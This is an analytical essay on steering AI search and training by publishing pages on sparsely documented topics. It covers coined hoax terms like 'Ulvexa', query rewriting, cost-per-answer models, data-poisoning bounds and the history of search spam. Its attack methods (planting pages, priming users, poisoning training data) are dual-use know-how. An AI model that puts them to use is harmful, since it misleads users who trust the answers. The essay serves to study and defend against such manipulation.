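# Why sparsely documented topics are the cheapest targets for steering AI answers

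## How AI answers draw on sources, and what counts as a sparse topic

AI systems take their facts from documents, so whoever writes the documents has some power over the answers. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hoax supplement named "Ulvexa". Its promoter chose the name because no web page used it, then wrote a few pages about it. When a parent asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for a child, the chatbot searches the web, finds only the promoter's pages and writes a confident reply that cites them.

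The promoter has steered the answer. Steering means getting an AI system to give the answer an outsider wants by publishing content, without access to the system itself. A planted page is one that somebody published to steer AI answers. Any other page is an honest source, even if it is mistaken. There was no honest source on Ulvexa, so the promoter had no competition. It is harder to say whether steering takes more effort as honest sources accumulate, and that depends on how a page gets into an answer.

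### Two routes from a document to an answer

AI answers draw on sources partly through training. A language model can state many things without looking them up because it learned them from text (its trained-in knowledge). A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, fetches a document, and the developers extract and filter its text. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting that text, along with trillions of other words. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists both the company's own crawler, ClaudeBot, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on.

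Most crawled documents never reach a model's training data, and no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched, as *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, filtering cuts 252.6 billion crawled documents by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion, before the developers remove exact and near-duplicate copies. Exact copies alone can make up most of a crawl. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 245 billion raw pages falling to 97 billion once the developers had discarded pages with identical text. An outsider who pastes one article onto a hundred sites therefore gains little influence over the training data, though a hundred reworded versions might fare better. Filtering can also remove honest sources. Beam's developers found that standard quality filters, at their usual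 settings, discarded a good deal of high-quality technical writing, a serious loss for any subject that had only a few such pages.

The other route is AI search, which uses the web roughly as it is when someone asks. The general method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system retrieves documents and places them in the model's input before the model answers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, the system decides whether to search, turns the request into one or more queries, retrieves results and writes an answer with links. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes another step before the writing, in which a reranker scores the retrieved pages for relevance and credibility.

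The system often answers without searching. In *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands surface in AI search, only 20 of 80 prompts from real users triggered a ChatGPT search, including 18 of the 23 commercial prompts and two of the other 57. Liu and colleagues found much higher rates, from 81% to 100% across ten platforms, but their questions centered on product comparisons, version-specific technical facts, recent news and collected opinion, which a model has good reason to search for. A question about Ulvexa probably triggers a search too, since the word is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

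The system then rewrites the user's question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8; the system might send a search partner "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and follow up with a narrower query. Google describes a "query fan-out" for its AI features, where a question about a weedy lawn also prompts searches for herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, captured the data stream behind ChatGPT's web answers for 80 questions, asking each 20 times. In the two newest "Instant" settings they studied, they never saw ChatGPT search for the user's exact words. An outsider who wants a planted page to surface therefore has to match the rewritten query.

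AI systems then cite only some of the pages they find. With GPT-5.5 Instant, Jiang and colleagues counted an average of 1.45 queries, about 23 main candidate pages and about 6.5 cited pages per answer. A slower "Thinking" setting, tested on a smaller and different set of questions, sent nearly 12 queries and gathered about 74 candidates, yet cited fewer than eight. Citation counts also vary a lot by platform, and Liu and colleagues found 6.5 per question on Qwen and 52 on Grok. A planted page has to outrank most of its competitors when hundreds of good pages compete for a few citations, but if a topic has only three pages, all of them can be cited and ranking makes very little difference.

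The choice of pages also changes from run to run. Over 20 runs of the same question, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved 132 different pages on average, and 44.5% of them appeared in only one run. The same question gets a range of answers, and an outsider may steer some of them but not all.

The two routes differ most in speed. AI search takes hours or days. Liu and colleagues waited between 24 hours and more than five days for a citation on the platforms that picked up their experimental posts, and less than an hour in one separate trial. Google indexed Guerra and colleagues' test pages within 48 hours when the site was well established or the researchers had submitted the page by hand. However, crawlers associated with AI companies took ten days to find the pages on the established site.

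Training usually takes months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, so a page published just before the cutoff could not influence the model's users through its training for more than four months. The gap can be shorter. Anthropic reports that some of the training data for Claude Opus 5, released on July 23, 2026, dates from that same month. Models also retain what they learn in training. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5 before June 2027, and until then the model can retain what it learned from a web page even after the page is gone.

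### What a single answer hides

Someone who typed "Ulvexa" into an ordinary search engine would get an odd-looking list of results. The signs Guerra and colleagues mention are a strange mix of results, blogs, fringe forums and no reputable sites. An AI-written answer removes most of those signs, because three pages by one author and thirty pages by thirty laboratories can both become a fluent paragraph with a few links under it.

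AI search answers still link to their sources, but few readers seem to follow the links. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, cite a Pew analysis of Google users in the United States, who clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. This is only a correlation, since summaries may appear more often for questions that need less clicking anyway. Aral and colleagues also compared AI and traditional results for 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found less variety in the AI responses in every category of information. When a model answers from its training alone, readers may have no links to follow at all.

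### Counting sources

A source here is any page or document that an answer can draw on. Sources are independent if they don't copy one another or share an owner or author. Forty news sites that reprint one press release count as one independent source, and so do the Ulvexa pages, no matter how many the promoter writes.

A sparse topic is one on which a given question has few or no independent honest sources. Many sparse topics lie in the long tail, the very large number of topics that are each rarely written or asked about, but the two categories differ because a famous subject can also have many questions that nobody has answered. For example, the 2026 Singapore Airshow was a prominent event, but no source had explained why all the small aircraft there were red, because Guerra and colleagues invented that false claim for a test.

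The sources AI search retrieves on a topic may be even sparser than the web's coverage of it. Aral and colleagues found that AI search linked more often than traditional search to the thousand most visited websites and less often to smaller ones. This could help or hinder steering, because it keeps out the hobbyist who has the one good page on an obscure subject but may also keep out a planted page on a site few people visit.

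### Five ways to be sparse

Sometimes a topic has no sources at all. An outsider can guarantee this by coining the term, as with Ulvexa, and then no honest source will contradict the page they plant.

Sometimes the few pages on a topic are poor, old or irrelevant. In the best-known case, which involved no steering, Google's AI summaries gave advice in May 2024 on how many rocks a person should eat. Google explained in *AI Overviews* that hardly anyone had written seriously on the question. A geological software firm had republished a satirical article about it, so the summary linked to one of the only pages available. Google called this a "data void", an established term for a search query with little or no reliable content behind it. Searches that use outdated terms also find little reliable content, because writers abandon a term before searchers do. The same is true of loaded questions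 that embed a conspiracy, which reputable authors seldom answer as worded.

A topic can also look well documented when nearly all its pages copy one source. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based sites that post tens of thousands of articles a week, all copied from Russian state media and similar outlets. She also cites a Russian state media report that a Danish F-16 instructor named "Jepp Hansen" had been killed in Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before the story, the only Jepp Hansen to be found online was an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant; afterwards, several chatbots repeated the death as fact. Counting pages greatly overstates how well such a topic is documented. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells data on false claims to AI developers and so has an interest in the problem, but the difference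 between pages and independent sources doesn't depend on her figures.

Good sources may exist but use different words from the question. During a 2018 scandal, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially led searchers to separate clusters of pages with different slants. Guerra and colleagues built artificial cases of the same sort, such as "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication. AI search should handle this better than older search engines did, since it rewrites the query before searching, and Google tells website owners that its systems can match synonyms and general meaning. However, Google is describing its own product and gives no error rate. When the matching fails, the system can't use the honest sources, so a topic's sparsity should be judged by how many sources the system can find.

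A topic can also be sparse because good sources have not appeared yet. After the November 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, false claims blaming left-wing groups were online before any official account. Such gaps close on their own, often within days, so an outsider can exploit them through AI search but hardly ever through training.

Small languages can combine several of these. Sadeghi cites tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Little reliable text exists in those languages, and what exists may arrive late. A network that translates one story into all of them creates copies faster than local newsrooms can check them. But NewsGuard's own tests found chatbots doing worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, which have enormous amounts of text, much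 of it in news markets full of state-affiliated outlets, so size isn't the whole explanation. Query rewriting also affects which sources a chatbot finds. Given questions in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in about 70% of runs. If it treats Danish the same way, the answer to a Danish question may benefit from the whole English-language web, or it may miss the one Danish page that had the facts.

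### The claim

More precisely, the claim is that the cost per steered answer rises with the number of independent honest sources on that question. "Cost" covers whatever the outsider spends on writing, hosting, accounts and waiting. "Answer" means the system's response to one question, however many people ask it. Because responses vary between runs, an answer counts as "steered" if the response the outsider wants appears in some fixed share of them. Comparisons must also keep the system, the kind of question and the sort of falsehood the same.

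Guerra and colleagues got a single planted page into 31% of responses on deliberately empty questions. This shows that steering can take little effort on sparse topics, but not how much more it would take elsewhere. They note that success varied so widely among their empty questions that a simple comparison with well-documented topics would confuse the effect of the topic with the effect of the gap.

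Sparse topics don't necessarily give an outsider the best return, though people often infer this from their low cost, because return also depends on the audience. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so controlling that answer would have been worth almost nothing. The Ulvexa promoter has to get parents to ask about Ulvexa, perhaps by praising it in a parents' forum, and that work adds to the total cost even though the planted pages cost very little. Someone who steers an answer about a popular product may spend far more per question and still get a better return.

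Even if sparse topics are the cheapest to manipulate, most manipulation may happen elsewhere. Only a count of real campaigns could settle this, but sellers have the clearest motive and the largest budgets, and judging by the 80 prompts in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, ChatGPT is most likely to search when the question is commercial. Manipulators may therefore concentrate on well-documented markets despite the higher cost.

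## Theory of how cost depends on the number of independent sources

Even in a very simple model, steering costs more as honest sources accumulate, though in the model's simplest form the cost soon stops rising.

### Counting pages

Suppose an AI system reads at most k pages on a question and adopts the claim that most of them make. The web holds h honest pages, which all give the true answer, and an outsider plants pages that all give the same false one. When the system can read everything, the outsider needs one page more than the honest side has, or h + 1. When there are too many pages to read, the outsider only needs a majority of the k pages that the system does read, which takes half of k, rounded down, plus one. The outsider pays the smaller of these two numbers:

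planted pages = min(h, ⌊k/2⌋) + 1

With k = 10, one planted page is enough if there are no honest pages, as with Ulvexa. Four are needed if there are three honest pages, and six if there are five or more, because six pages are a majority of any ten. The maximum may be lower in practice. GPT-5.5 Instant cited about 6.5 pages per answer in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, and with k = 7 the maximum is four.

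The formula makes an answer about aspirin no harder to steer than one about a supplement with five honest pages, but only because it assumes that the system reads every planted page. On a popular topic, getting those pages read is the hard part. With five honest pages and six planted ones, the system reads all but one, so the planted pages only have to outrank the weakest honest page. With 5,000 honest pages, all six planted pages have to reach the top ten, so each must outrank the fifth-best honest page. If ranking scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fifth-best honest page scores about 0.17 on average when there are five honest pages, 0.55 when there are ten and 0.95 when there are a hundred. As honest pages increase, the number of planted pages needed levels off, but each one keeps getting harder to rank high enough. Guerra and colleagues similarly assume that real attackers find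 visibility hard to buy in bulk because old, established domains are scarce and expensive.

### Weighing pages against what a model already knows

Real systems may give some pages more weight than others, and a language model usually has some knowledge from training before it reads any pages. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can account for both. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a source gets such questions right 80% of the time. The source is four times as likely to back an answer if it is true as if it is false (0.8 against 0.2), so its support multiplies the odds of that answer by four. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each such source adds ln 4, about 1.39, to the log-odds of the answer it backs.

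Now suppose training has left the model with odds of 99 to 1 against a falsehood, or 4.6 in log-odds. Three planted pages add up to 4.16, which gives the falsehood a 39% chance. A fourth brings the total to 5.55 and the chance to 72%, so four pages are enough to make the falsehood more likely than not. Each honest page would cancel one planted page. In general, the outsider needs (p − h) × w to exceed L, where p is the number of planted pages, h is the number of honest pages, w is the weight of one page, and L is the initial log-odds against the falsehood.

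If the model has no prior view, L is zero and the result is again a simple majority count. One planted page with no honest competitors then raises the model's confidence in the page's claim from 50% to 80%. The table shows how many planted pages it takes to tip the answer when the system reads at most ten pages and trusts them all equally.

| Honest pages | No prior view | 99 to 1 against the falsehood |
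|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 6 | 7 |

On a crowded topic, the outsider has to plant just one extra page to overcome a prior of 99 to 1. But if each page multiplies the odds by four, ten pages multiply them by about a million, so a model with a prior stronger than a million to one would keep the true answer even if all ten pages were planted. Nothing in training forces a language model to follow Bayes' rule, however, and only experiments can show how much the pages in its input change its confidence.

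A model's trained-in knowledge comes largely from the same web as the honest pages that compete with a planted one, so these two protections tend to be strong or weak together. A model usually has a firm prior about a subject with thousands of pages, and a planted page must also outrank the strong ones among them. A sparse topic often has neither protection. Even when the training data doesn't cover a subject, though, it may cover similar claims. It may contain no mention of Ulvexa but plenty about miracle supplements, so "Ulvexa cures autism" should start with worse odds than "Ulvexa comes in tablets". A falsehood is therefore easiest to plant when it is both new and unremarkable.

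An outsider can also try to raise the weight the model gives each page. Two pages are enough to overcome odds of 99 to 1 against a claim if the model treats each source as right 95% of the time, but it takes twelve if the model treats each as right 60% of the time. One article on a trusted site may therefore replace several on less trusted sites.

The log-odds add up this way only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Four pages by one author should count as one source. A model that treated them that way would still put the odds at about 25 to 1 against the falsehood, but one that treated them as four independent sources would accept it.

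### What no method of counting can fix

A cleverer way of combining sources would not remove the problem. An estimate's breakdown point, in the finite-sample version that Donoho and Huber introduced in 1983, is the smallest share of the data that somebody must replace to push the estimate as far off as they like. An average of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one absurd value can shift it by any amount. The median has a breakdown point of one half. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, prove that one half is the maximum for any estimator that shifts with the data, so that adding ten to each value adds ten to the estimate. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, had already found the same figure for a broad family of alternatives to the median.

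Davies and Gather show why with an example that has three readings of 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and three more that equal the same numbers plus a huge constant. Either cluster could be the honest one, and there is no way to tell which from the six numbers alone. On the web, an outsider adds pages instead of replacing them, so reaching one half takes as many planted pages as there are honest ones. For a system that reads everything, that means one planted page on a topic with one honest page, and a thousand on a topic with a thousand.

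Davies and Gather point out that anyone who knows the range of possible values in advance can raise the breakdown point to 1. Such knowledge is the statistical counterpart of what a model learned in training. But it only keeps the estimate within the known range. If a buyer knows that a machine part costs between $10 and $20, false reports can't push the estimate to $1,000, but they can still push it to $20.

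*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what a learner can do when half the data or less is honest. The learner can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. It can also use a small set of verified data to choose from the list, and the number of verified points it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. An AI system could similarly report both of two conflicting claims, or check them against one trusted source. Both methods need some honest data. When every page about Ulvexa comes from its promoter, a list of the claims on those pages may not contain the truth.

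These results also assume that the system has an accurate count of its sources. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why it often doesn't. Douceur studied peer-to-peer networks, in which unfamiliar computers share work. These networks guard against bad participants by giving the same job to several computers, but the safeguard fails if those computers are really a single participant using several names. Douceur calls the participants entities and the names they present identities. He shows that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one entity can always pass for more than one, except under conditions he considers unrealistic for any large network.

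A network can require each identity to complete a resource-intensive task, but an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present ten identities. If each bad entity can pass for ten, a system that can tolerate half of its identities being bad can tolerate only 5% of its entities being bad. When the network tests identities at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources to present any number. And if accepted identities can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of attackers can admit as many false ones as it likes. The web has similar weaknesses, since sites appear at different times and a link works somewhat like a voucher.

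*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, and adds that in practice somebody has to check identities by hand or in person. But Douceur's result covers only what an attacker can do, not how much it costs. A hundred new domains with invented authors cost some money, and a hundred old domains with good reputations cost far more. Requiring several independent sources can therefore make steering more expensive, although it can't make it impossible.

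### Believing what appears only once

A similar limit applies to training. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get a question right, no defense can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. They prove this for several cases, of which the closest to obscure facts is a list of m unrelated items whose labels a learner can only memorize. The learner needs about m examples to have a good chance of seeing any given item, so the limit is about N/m, the average number of examples per item. In a training set with a million examples of 100,000 unrelated facts, about ten poisoned examples are enough to corrupt a chosen fact. The attacker in the proof can delete honest examples as well as add false ones, whereas an outsider on the web can normally only add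 them. If the conjecture holds generally, facts that follow a pattern are safer, because a learner needs fewer examples to get them right.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows that a learner would be less accurate if it refused to accept anything it had seen only once. Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species in one setting. Many groups are so rare that a training set of n examples includes just one member of each. Some of these groups make up about one in n of all cases, which is common enough to come up again when the model is in use, so memorizing their only example improves accuracy. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever recur. A single example doesn't reveal which sort of group it came from, so the learner has to memorize both sorts to benefit from the first.

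Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible items, where the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are items that appear only once. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner is wrong about 15% of the time, and a learner that fails to fit those one-off examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher.

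The same argument applies to wrong labels. If a mislabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, a learner can infer the right label from them and ignore the wrong one. If it has no neighbors, the best policy is to accept its label, provided that such labels are more likely to be right than wrong. *SoK (2023)*, a review of research on memorization, concludes that mislabeled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. The only page on a sparsely documented topic is like an example with no neighbors, so a learner that must accept true claims about such topics after seeing them once will also accept false ones.

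The proviso matters because Feldman has honest mistakes in mind, whereas outsiders who plant pages choose where to put them. If they filled enough of the long tail with falsehoods, a lone claim would no longer be likely to be true, and a good learner should stop accepting such claims, even though it would lose the rare truths too. The theory is also about classifying items, which is much simpler than writing answers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail (2025)* says it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent more typical datasets. Experiments give the theory some support, at least for images. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that a model's accuracy fell significantly when they removed the memorized examples from its training set. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition (2025)* suggests that memorized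 examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features, which would make refusing them even more harmful.

### Simulated contests over a data void

The theory so far assumes that the honest side does not respond. In practice, journalists and fact-checkers publish rebuttals. *Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) simulates this as a game between a "disinformer" and a "mitigator", using Wikipedia as a miniature web. In each of four scenarios, the researchers chose two opposed articles, such as Rationalism and Empiricism, and arbitrarily gave one to the disinformer. Each side's pages were the articles that linked to its own article but not to the other. The researchers removed all of these pages from the collection to create a void, then let each side put back one page per turn.

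Each page was ranked by the average of its relevance to the query and its PageRank, a score based on the links it receives from other pages. Each side's total was the sum of 1/rank over its pages, so a page in first place counted as much as the pages in second, third and sixth place combined.

In all four scenarios, the side with fewer pages won once both sides had used all their pages, so a majority count would have picked the wrong winner each time. Rationalism beat Empiricism with 58 pages against 117, and Keynesian economics beat classical economics with 90 against 240. The winners' pages ranked higher, which supports the idea that on a contested topic an outsider's effort must go mainly into ranking highly.

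The order of publication also mattered, especially early on. In the first half of the game, publishing the best-linked pages first was the mitigator's best strategy 95% of the time, while publishing in random order was best only 3% of the time. But the disinformer eventually won three of the four scenarios, so a quick response mostly delayed the disinformer's win. The researchers ran a similar game on a database of linked facts about films, where the choice of strategy made little difference when the mitigator had the weaker facts.

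Mannino and colleagues also traced the case of Nellie Ohr, who was little known online until mid-2017, when a conspiracy theory connected her to the investigation of Donald Trump's campaign and Russia. Pages that attacked the investigation were the first to fill Google's results for her name. Rebuttals followed, and the two sides' rankings shifted for about two years before settling. When the researchers replayed the case in their simulator, the order in which the rebuttals had actually appeared worked about as well as a random one, which they attributed to publishers acting without coordination. An outsider who moves first may therefore have some time before organized opposition arrives, even on a subject that later becomes well documented.

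The simulation is a poor guide to real prices. It sets a page's cost at e raised to the power of its PageRank, which lies between 0 and 1, so the most expensive possible page costs less than three times as much as the cheapest. Every simulated contest also starts with no pages on the topic, so the simulation doesn't test what it would cost to break into a topic that honest pages already fill, which is needed for a comparison with sparsely documented topics.

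### Cost per answer and cost per reader

Suppose a promoter can steer the answer about a little-known supplement with one $50 page, and 20 people ask about it. Steering the answer about a best-selling vitamin takes six pages on established sites at $1,000 each, but 60,000 people ask. The vitamin answer costs 120 times as much to steer, but only 10 cents per reader, compared with $2.50 for the supplement.

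Targeting a larger number of obscure questions does little by itself to lower the cost per person reached. A thousand questions like the one about the supplement would cost $50,000 and reach 20,000 people, which is still $2.50 per person, unless the pages could share expenses such as a domain.

The promoter can also lower the cost per reader by getting more people to ask the question. If $100 spent on posts in parents' forums got another 3,000 people to ask about the supplement, the cost would fall to about 5 cents per reader, half the vitamin's. Guerra and colleagues call this priming, and say it can happen in person or through WhatsApp groups, Reddit threads and news coverage. They cite Francesca Tripodi's account of Evangelical church groups in the United States, where members were told to search for an upcoming tax bill themselves instead of trusting mainstream coverage. Priming may also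 make the answer more persuasive, since people tend to trust what they believe they found on their own.

However, Guerra and colleagues didn't test priming. In their experiments, the user's prompt already includes the planted term or framing, so their success rate excludes the cost of getting users to include it. They didn't study users who ask which supplements are safe for children without naming Ulvexa. The promoter of the vitamin can advertise too, so priming narrows the gap only if creating interest in an unknown name is cheaper than adding to the interest in a famous one.

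A question with almost no sources can still have many readers, at least for a few days, when the news draws attention to it. *Data voids*, a 2019 report by Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, describes most voids as harmless until something makes many people search for the same term, such as a breaking story or a reporter's use of an unfamiliar phrase. *Datavoidant (2022)*, which presents a tool for dealing with political data voids, includes high demand in its definition of a data void.

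A few readers can also be enough when the stakes are high. Guerra and colleagues write that white nationalist groups published material around the phrase "black-on-white crime" that influenced the man who killed nine people at a church in South Carolina in 2015. In a more ordinary case, a lender might ask an AI system whether the owner of a small company has ever gone bankrupt, and be the only person to ask all year. If one $50 page changed the answer, the owner might get the loan, even though the cost per reader would be 500 times that of the vitamin.

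## What search-engine spam showed before AI answers

Search engines had a similar weakness long before AI search existed. Since the early 2000s, people have published pages and links to control search results on both sparsely and heavily documented topics. Their record is a rough test of whether they succeeded first, and with the least effort, where few other pages competed.

### A contest over a meaningless phrase

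In May 2004, the advertising network DarkBlue and the forum Search Guild launched a contest for experts in search engine optimization (SEO), the trade of getting pages to rank higher. Contestants competed to rank first on Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a meaningless phrase. Search Engine Journal's *Google Contest* reports that Google had no results for the phrase on May 7, the day the organizers announced it. One prize went to the top page on June 7 and another to the top page on July 7.

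Getting a page listed was easy, and new entries appeared every day, but reaching the top was harder because the contest had filled previously empty search results with competing pages. Anil Dash, a blogger from outside the SEO trade, won the July prize. He wrote one post on June 4 and asked his readers to link to it with the phrase. *Optimizing Search Engine Optimization* (Dash, 2004) recounts that he took first place late on June 8 and held it for the rest of the contest. The professionals had started four weeks earlier, but Google ranked pages largely by the links they received, and his blog was already well known.

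Ranking first for a topic with no existing pages therefore took very little effort until other people wanted the same spot, and then reputation decided who got it. Dash's post took him almost no effort only because he had spent years building an audience. No honest page ever displaced it, because the phrase was meaningless and nobody had a better claim to it. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) found the post still in first place fifteen years later.

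### Link campaigns

Pranksters also used links to make someone else's page rank for an insult, which was called a "Googlebomb". In late October 2003, the blogger George Johnston asked others to link the words "miserable failure" to the White House biography of George W. Bush. The biography didn't contain the phrase, but it was Google's second result for it by the last week of November and the first soon afterwards, according to Snopes' *Miserable Failure* (2003). ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure* put the number of links at a few hundred at most.

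The phrase was obscure, but some relevant pages used it. Dick Gephardt, a Democratic presidential candidate, had made it a slogan against Bush. ClickZ found that his campaign site fell from third to seventh in three weeks, and an *Atlantic Monthly* article about the slogan fell from second to sixth. Google's director of technology nevertheless said that the prank had not displaced any clearly legitimate site. There were evidently too few relevant pages to prevent a few hundred links from changing the rankings.

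Search Engine Watch's *Googlebombing Now A "Prank" And Not Web's Opinion, Says Google* reported that by 2005 the biography also ranked first for "failure" alone. This counts against the idea that only sparse topics are easy to manipulate, because a great many pages must have used such a common word. Perhaps few of them had attracted links labeled "failure", which would have left little competition on the signal Google was using.

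Google engineers Moulton and Carattini (2007) wrote in *A quick word about Googlebombs* that Googlebombs very rarely happened for common queries, because a lack of relevant results was part of what made them work. They counted fewer than a hundred well-known ones. Google had given them low priority because so few people searched for the phrases, but it changed its mind when more users began to take the results for Google's own opinion. In January 2007 it introduced an algorithm that analyzed links to detect Googlebombs and usually returned commentary about the prank instead. That worked well for "miserable failure", which journalists had written about at length, but there would have been no commentary to return for a prank that nobody had written about.

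Google also had to keep rerunning part of the fix. Cutts explains in *Detecting Googlebombs* that one algorithm found Googlebombs and another suppressed them. The second ran all the time, but the first had to process Google's whole index and ran only five or six times in 2008. In January 2009 a search for "failure" again led to the White House site, where Barack Obama's page had inherited the old links. Google reran the detection algorithm after press coverage, and this time it detected the Googlebomb. An obscure Googlebomb might have lasted much longer, because nobody would have complained about it.

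### Content farms

Googlebombs are weak evidence of which topics a manipulator with a budget would target, because pranksters choose phrases for their humor. Content farms, companies that mass-produced cheap articles to attract visitors from search engines, chose their topics by calculation. They mostly wanted advertising revenue and had no particular claim to spread, but like a manipulator, they had to get their pages in front of searchers.

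The best known was Demand Media. Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* quotes a *Wired* account of the formula the company used to assign articles. The formula combined what people were searching for, what advertisers would pay to appear beside those words, and how many web pages already contained them. The number of existing pages mattered because an article on the fifth page of Google's results would earn little. The formula's inventor, when asked for the company's most valuable topic, named "Where can I donate a car in Dallas?", partly because there was "very little competition".

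WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina* follows an article on making butterflies for cake decorating. The writer got $15, the copy editor $2.50 and three people who worked on the headline eight cents each, for a total of $17.74. Advertisers paid $15 to $20 for a click on a car-donation ad, and 17% of readers clicked when they saw the word "car". At those rates, five to seven readers of the Dallas car-donation article would have brought in enough ad revenue to cover the cost of the butterfly article, before Google took its share. Demand Media was publishing about 4,000 pieces a day.

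Demand Media looked for sparsely covered topics with an audience that advertisers would pay to reach. A question with no competition and no readers would have failed the first two parts of its formula. This supports the view that easy targets attract manipulators only when there is some demand for the topic.

Google responded with an update known as Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (February 24, 2011) describes the update, which noticeably affected 11.8% of queries in the United States. The update lowered the rankings of sites that copied others or were of little use, and raised those with original reporting and research. Demoting whole sites made the business riskier, since a publisher's weak articles could now lower the rankings of its good ones.

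Sparse topics seem to have been harder to clean up. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and went deeper into the "long tail" of low-quality sites, which its algorithm might not have been able to assess before. Google launched Panda in other languages on August 12, more than five months after the American launch (*High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011). Panda reordered existing pages, so if every page on a question was poor, the top result was still poor.

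### Were the less popular searches worse?

*Fashion Crimes* (Moore, Leontiadis and Christin, 2011) comes closest to a direct measurement. From July 2010 to April 2011, the researchers searched Google and Yahoo for suddenly popular terms and for 495 terms that were popular all year. They then looked for sites that spread malware and sites that existed only to show ads. One of the ad sites, eworldpost.com, appeared for 549 trending terms. In the paper's screenshot of the site, only eight words of the article were visible among the ads.

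Malicious sites made up 0.08% of the results for trending terms and 0.04% for permanently popular ones. Among the trending terms, both kinds of site did best on the less popular and less profitable ones. This fits the claim that sparsely documented topics are easier targets, and also the warning that easier targets are worth less.

However, popularity here means the number of searches, which is only a proxy for the number of good pages. A quarter of the permanently popular terms still returned a malicious site at least once, compared with 18% of the trending ones, though the researchers searched for the popular terms for months and dropped each trending term soon after interest faded. Just 629 ad-filled sites accounted for 3% of all the results for trending terms, and at least one appeared in the results for 77% of the terms.

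Retailers spent money on crowded searches too. WNYC Studios' *Matt Cutts, Head of Google's Web Spam Team* recounts that in early 2011 Google penalized J.C. Penney for links its SEO contractors had arranged, and then Overstock.com, which had reportedly compensated students for linking to its pages. Both companies sold goods that many other shops sold, so they must have thought competing was worth the extra cost.

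### Five types of data void

By 2016 some manipulators were seeking out searches with few useful results. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, danah boyd recalls reading forums where people discussed how to beat Google by capturing terms that hardly anyone used. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, called these gaps "data voids". The first version of his report with boyd, *Data voids* (May 2018), uses Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people, to show how easily results for an ordinary name could be manipulated. Google and Bing both showed counts of tens of thousands of results, but the first page was mostly automatic entries from weather, property and directory sites. Golebiewski and boyd judged that new pages containing the name could reach the first page fairly easily with a little SEO, but they didn't test this.

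The 2018 version describes three types of void, one of which can arise without anyone manipulating results, as when an image search for "CEO" returned dozens of white men. The 2019 version describes five types, which differ in why good pages are missing and for how long.

Breaking news creates a void when people search for a name before reporters have written about it. Within hours of the Sutherland Springs shooting, people were posting on Twitter and Reddit to link the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement. They chose those sites because search engines showed them prominently when there was little else to show. Some also used fake accounts to ask journalists leading questions. *Newsweek* covered the rumor, which gave it a link from a national magazine that the people behind it had not paid for. The headline began "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders" and went on to attribute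 the claim to far-right media, but search results cut off the attribution.

Strategic new terms take longer to work. For years, conspiracy theorists published material calling the victims of mass shootings "crisis actors", meaning paid performers, when hardly any reputable outlet used the phrase. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, CNN interviewed a student, David Hogg, so that he could deny being one. Other programs picked up the term, and people who searched for it found the conspiracy theorists' pages first. According to Nieman Lab, debunking videos eventually began to overtake those pages but also helped spread the theory.

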